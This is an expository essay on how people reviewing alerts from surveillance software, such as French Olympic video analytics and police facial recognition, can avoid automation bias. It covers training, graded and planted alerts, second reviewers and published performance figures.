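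Even a reviewer who satisfies the AI Act might not satisfy data protection law. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A shop whose guards turn away every customer the software flags could face the same argument, whether or not a person confirms each alert.

### Training and the picture on the screen

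French organisations varied widely in how they interpreted their duty to train operators. According to the Comité d’évaluation, RATP's sessions on the software lasted about an hour. The Paris police gave a two-hour module, and SNCF gave three, one of them on ethics, which the law did not require. In Cannes, the supplier held a day-long session at each event. The Sénat called for more training and for the same content everywhere.

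What operators learn in training matters more than how many hours it lasts. The French software was easy to use, so an hour may have been enough to learn the controls, but learning to tell real intruders from reflections and shadows takes longer. The earlier experiment with West Point cadets also suggested that people who are good at the task itself need a machine's advice less.

The same organisations disagreed about what operators should see. RATP wanted the software to mark the cause of an alert on the picture, which was possible only during set-up. SNCF feared that these marks would sway operators, and the police in Cannes likewise stressed that officers should watch actively.

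Both had a point. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a box around the moving branch would have shown at once that the alarm was false. But a box labelled "gun" around a teenager's hand encourages people to see a gun. Marks can also draw attention away from the rest of the picture. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks possible tumours on breast scans. When the software failed to mark a cancer, readers who used it were less likely to find that cancer than readers without it.

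A control room could show the image without the mark first, then add the mark when the operator asks for it or has given a first opinion. SNCF's operators would then judge for themselves, and RATP's would still see what triggered the alert. The French trial did not compare the two displays.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's reduces over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people a simulated AI's advice about ingredients in meals. Some participants had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw it immediately with an explanation, but they liked these arrangements less. Committing first does not eliminate over-reliance, since the pathologists described earlier had judged every image alone and still changed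 some right answers to wrong ones.

The method is harder to apply to surveillance because an alert already contains the software's conclusion. A control room could hide the label and ask the operator to describe what is happening in the video. That would suit a supposed weapon or fall, but an operator might overlook a small gun that the label would have helped them find. For faces, the software could mix real alerts with pairs it had scored below the threshold, so that reviewers could no longer assume that every pair they were shown had been flagged as a match. Checking the extra pairs would take time, so this is more practical for a detective than for an officer watching a moving crowd.

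### Graded alerts

A graded alert indicates how likely it is to be right. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded alerts with ordinary ones among people who also had a second task to do. With graded alerts, participants complied more with alarms and did better at both tasks. Results were best when they could also check the underlying data, as a camera operator usually can.

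Operators have to understand what the grade means, though. Seeing a similarity score did not significantly help the people in Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiments, and the software's 90% score in the Baltimore County case was a much poorer guide than the record of past alerts. A grade could give that record instead, for example "one in 100 of these has needed the police". One drawback of grading is that operators will probably neglect the lowest-graded alerts, including the few real emergencies among them.

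### Planted alerts and feedback

Airport screeners rarely see real threats, so airports use a system called threat image projection. It inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then displays a message that it was a test. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many threats they catch.

There is good evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that rarity mainly made people readier to answer "no", rather than worse at telling targets from other things. Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback reduced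 this tendency afterwards.

Accurate facial recognition rarely produces false matches, so a police force would plant lookalikes. Adding 100 a year to the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts would raise the share of false ones from 0.5% to 5%. Officers would probably then reject more false matches, but also more genuine ones, and these extra mistakes could easily outnumber the few false alerts that were not planted. A few minutes of practice before a shift carries the same risk but can also include genuine matches. In live use, planted alerts may be most useful for measuring how well reviewers perform, as long as the system reveals each test before anyone sends a patrol.

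Feedback can also improve people's judgement. *Feedback Training for Facial Image Comparison* (2014), by David White and colleagues, reports that people matched faces more accurately when they were told the right answer after each pair. Those who started with poor scores also got better at matching new faces.

Operators rarely get such complete feedback at work. If an officer stops somebody, the control room can find out whether the match was right, but if the operator rejects the alert, nobody learns who the person was. In the early London trials, this happened with 16 of 42 alerts. Operators who hear only about the alerts they accepted will learn of their false alarms but not of the wanted people they let go, and may grow steadily more cautious. Planted alerts correct this because the control room knows the right answer whatever the operator decides.

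### Second reviewers and recorded reasons

A second reviewer may add little if both people trust the same machine. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions and to miss events the machine had not announced. Those crews worked together instead of checking separately as described in Article 14, but two people who share a desk often work together too.

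RATP had two people check an alert whenever there was doubt. This saves time, since most alerts need only one person, but a reviewer who is confidently wrong will not ask for help. A control room could instead require a second opinion for any response that could do serious harm, such as sending armed officers, and hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This supports having reviewers record their reasons, though the experiment did not test written reasons.

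The form should make accepting and rejecting an alert equally easy. A busy operator will accept alerts if only rejection needs an explanation, and will send nobody if only dispatch needs one. A short menu of reasons would be enough for both, with choices such as "staff already there", "authorised worker" or "nobody close enough to help". If the French organisations had recorded these reasons, the evaluators could have counted how many correct alerts were useless because of the extra police at the Olympics and how many would have been useless at any time.

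### Looking for what the software missed

All of these methods except practice with planted targets start with an alert, so they do little to catch events that the software never flags. SNCF tried a simple check for such events by comparing incident reports with the cameras and event types the software covered. It found no missed events, but this method can find only incidents that somebody else noticed and reported.

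Watching random samples of unflagged video is more thorough but works poorly for rare events. If staff watch 100 hours and find no missed events, the rate could still be as high as three per 100 hours (a standard 95% upper limit). SNCF's software analysed up to 300 feeds, or 7,200 hours of video in a full day, so that rate would mean 216 missed events a day. Staging events, as the French committee wanted, would give a clearer answer. If staff leave 50 bags in view of the cameras and the software flags 40, its miss rate is about one in five.

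Control rooms can also miss events by suppressing repeated alerts. RATP's supplier set a minimum delay between alerts of the same type from the same part of a camera's view. A long delay spares operators repeated alerts about one cleaner, but it could hide an intruder who appears before it ends. RATP shortened the delay to 30 seconds because its stations were busy.

### Figures that would let outsiders judge reviewers

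The annual reports on retrospective face searches that Article 26 requires will go to regulators, not to the public. An agency that wanted outsiders to judge its reviewers would need to publish:

| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Alerts accepted, rejected and never opened, by type | Whether reviewers approve nearly everything or cannot keep up |
| What responders found: correct, false or unresolved | How often an accepted alert is right |
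| Shares of planted correct and false alerts that reviewers accepted | How much the human check adds |
| Share of staged events that the software detected | How much the system misses |
| Typical checking time, and the share of decisions made within a few seconds | Whether reviewers have time to look |
| Reasons for sending or not sending someone | Whether correct alerts are useful |
| False alerts by ethnic group, sex and age, including those that reviewers rejected | Whether mistakes fall unevenly |

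Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, 20 of them false, and tests show that reviewers accept 95% of correct alerts and 20% of false ones. They will pass on about 76 correct alerts and four false ones, which raises the share of alerts that are correct from 80% to 95%. Outsiders could then see that the check spares 16 innocent people a stop but lets four wanted people go, and decide whether it is worthwhile.

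The agency should publish the counts behind each percentage, because small tests can mislead. If reviewers accept 20 of 100 planted false alerts, the true rate is probably between about 13% and 29%. If they accept 2 of 10, it could be from about 5% to more than 50%. The agency also has reason to withhold some details, since a list of stations where the software misses most intruders would help intruders. Yearly totals for the whole network would avoid that problem.
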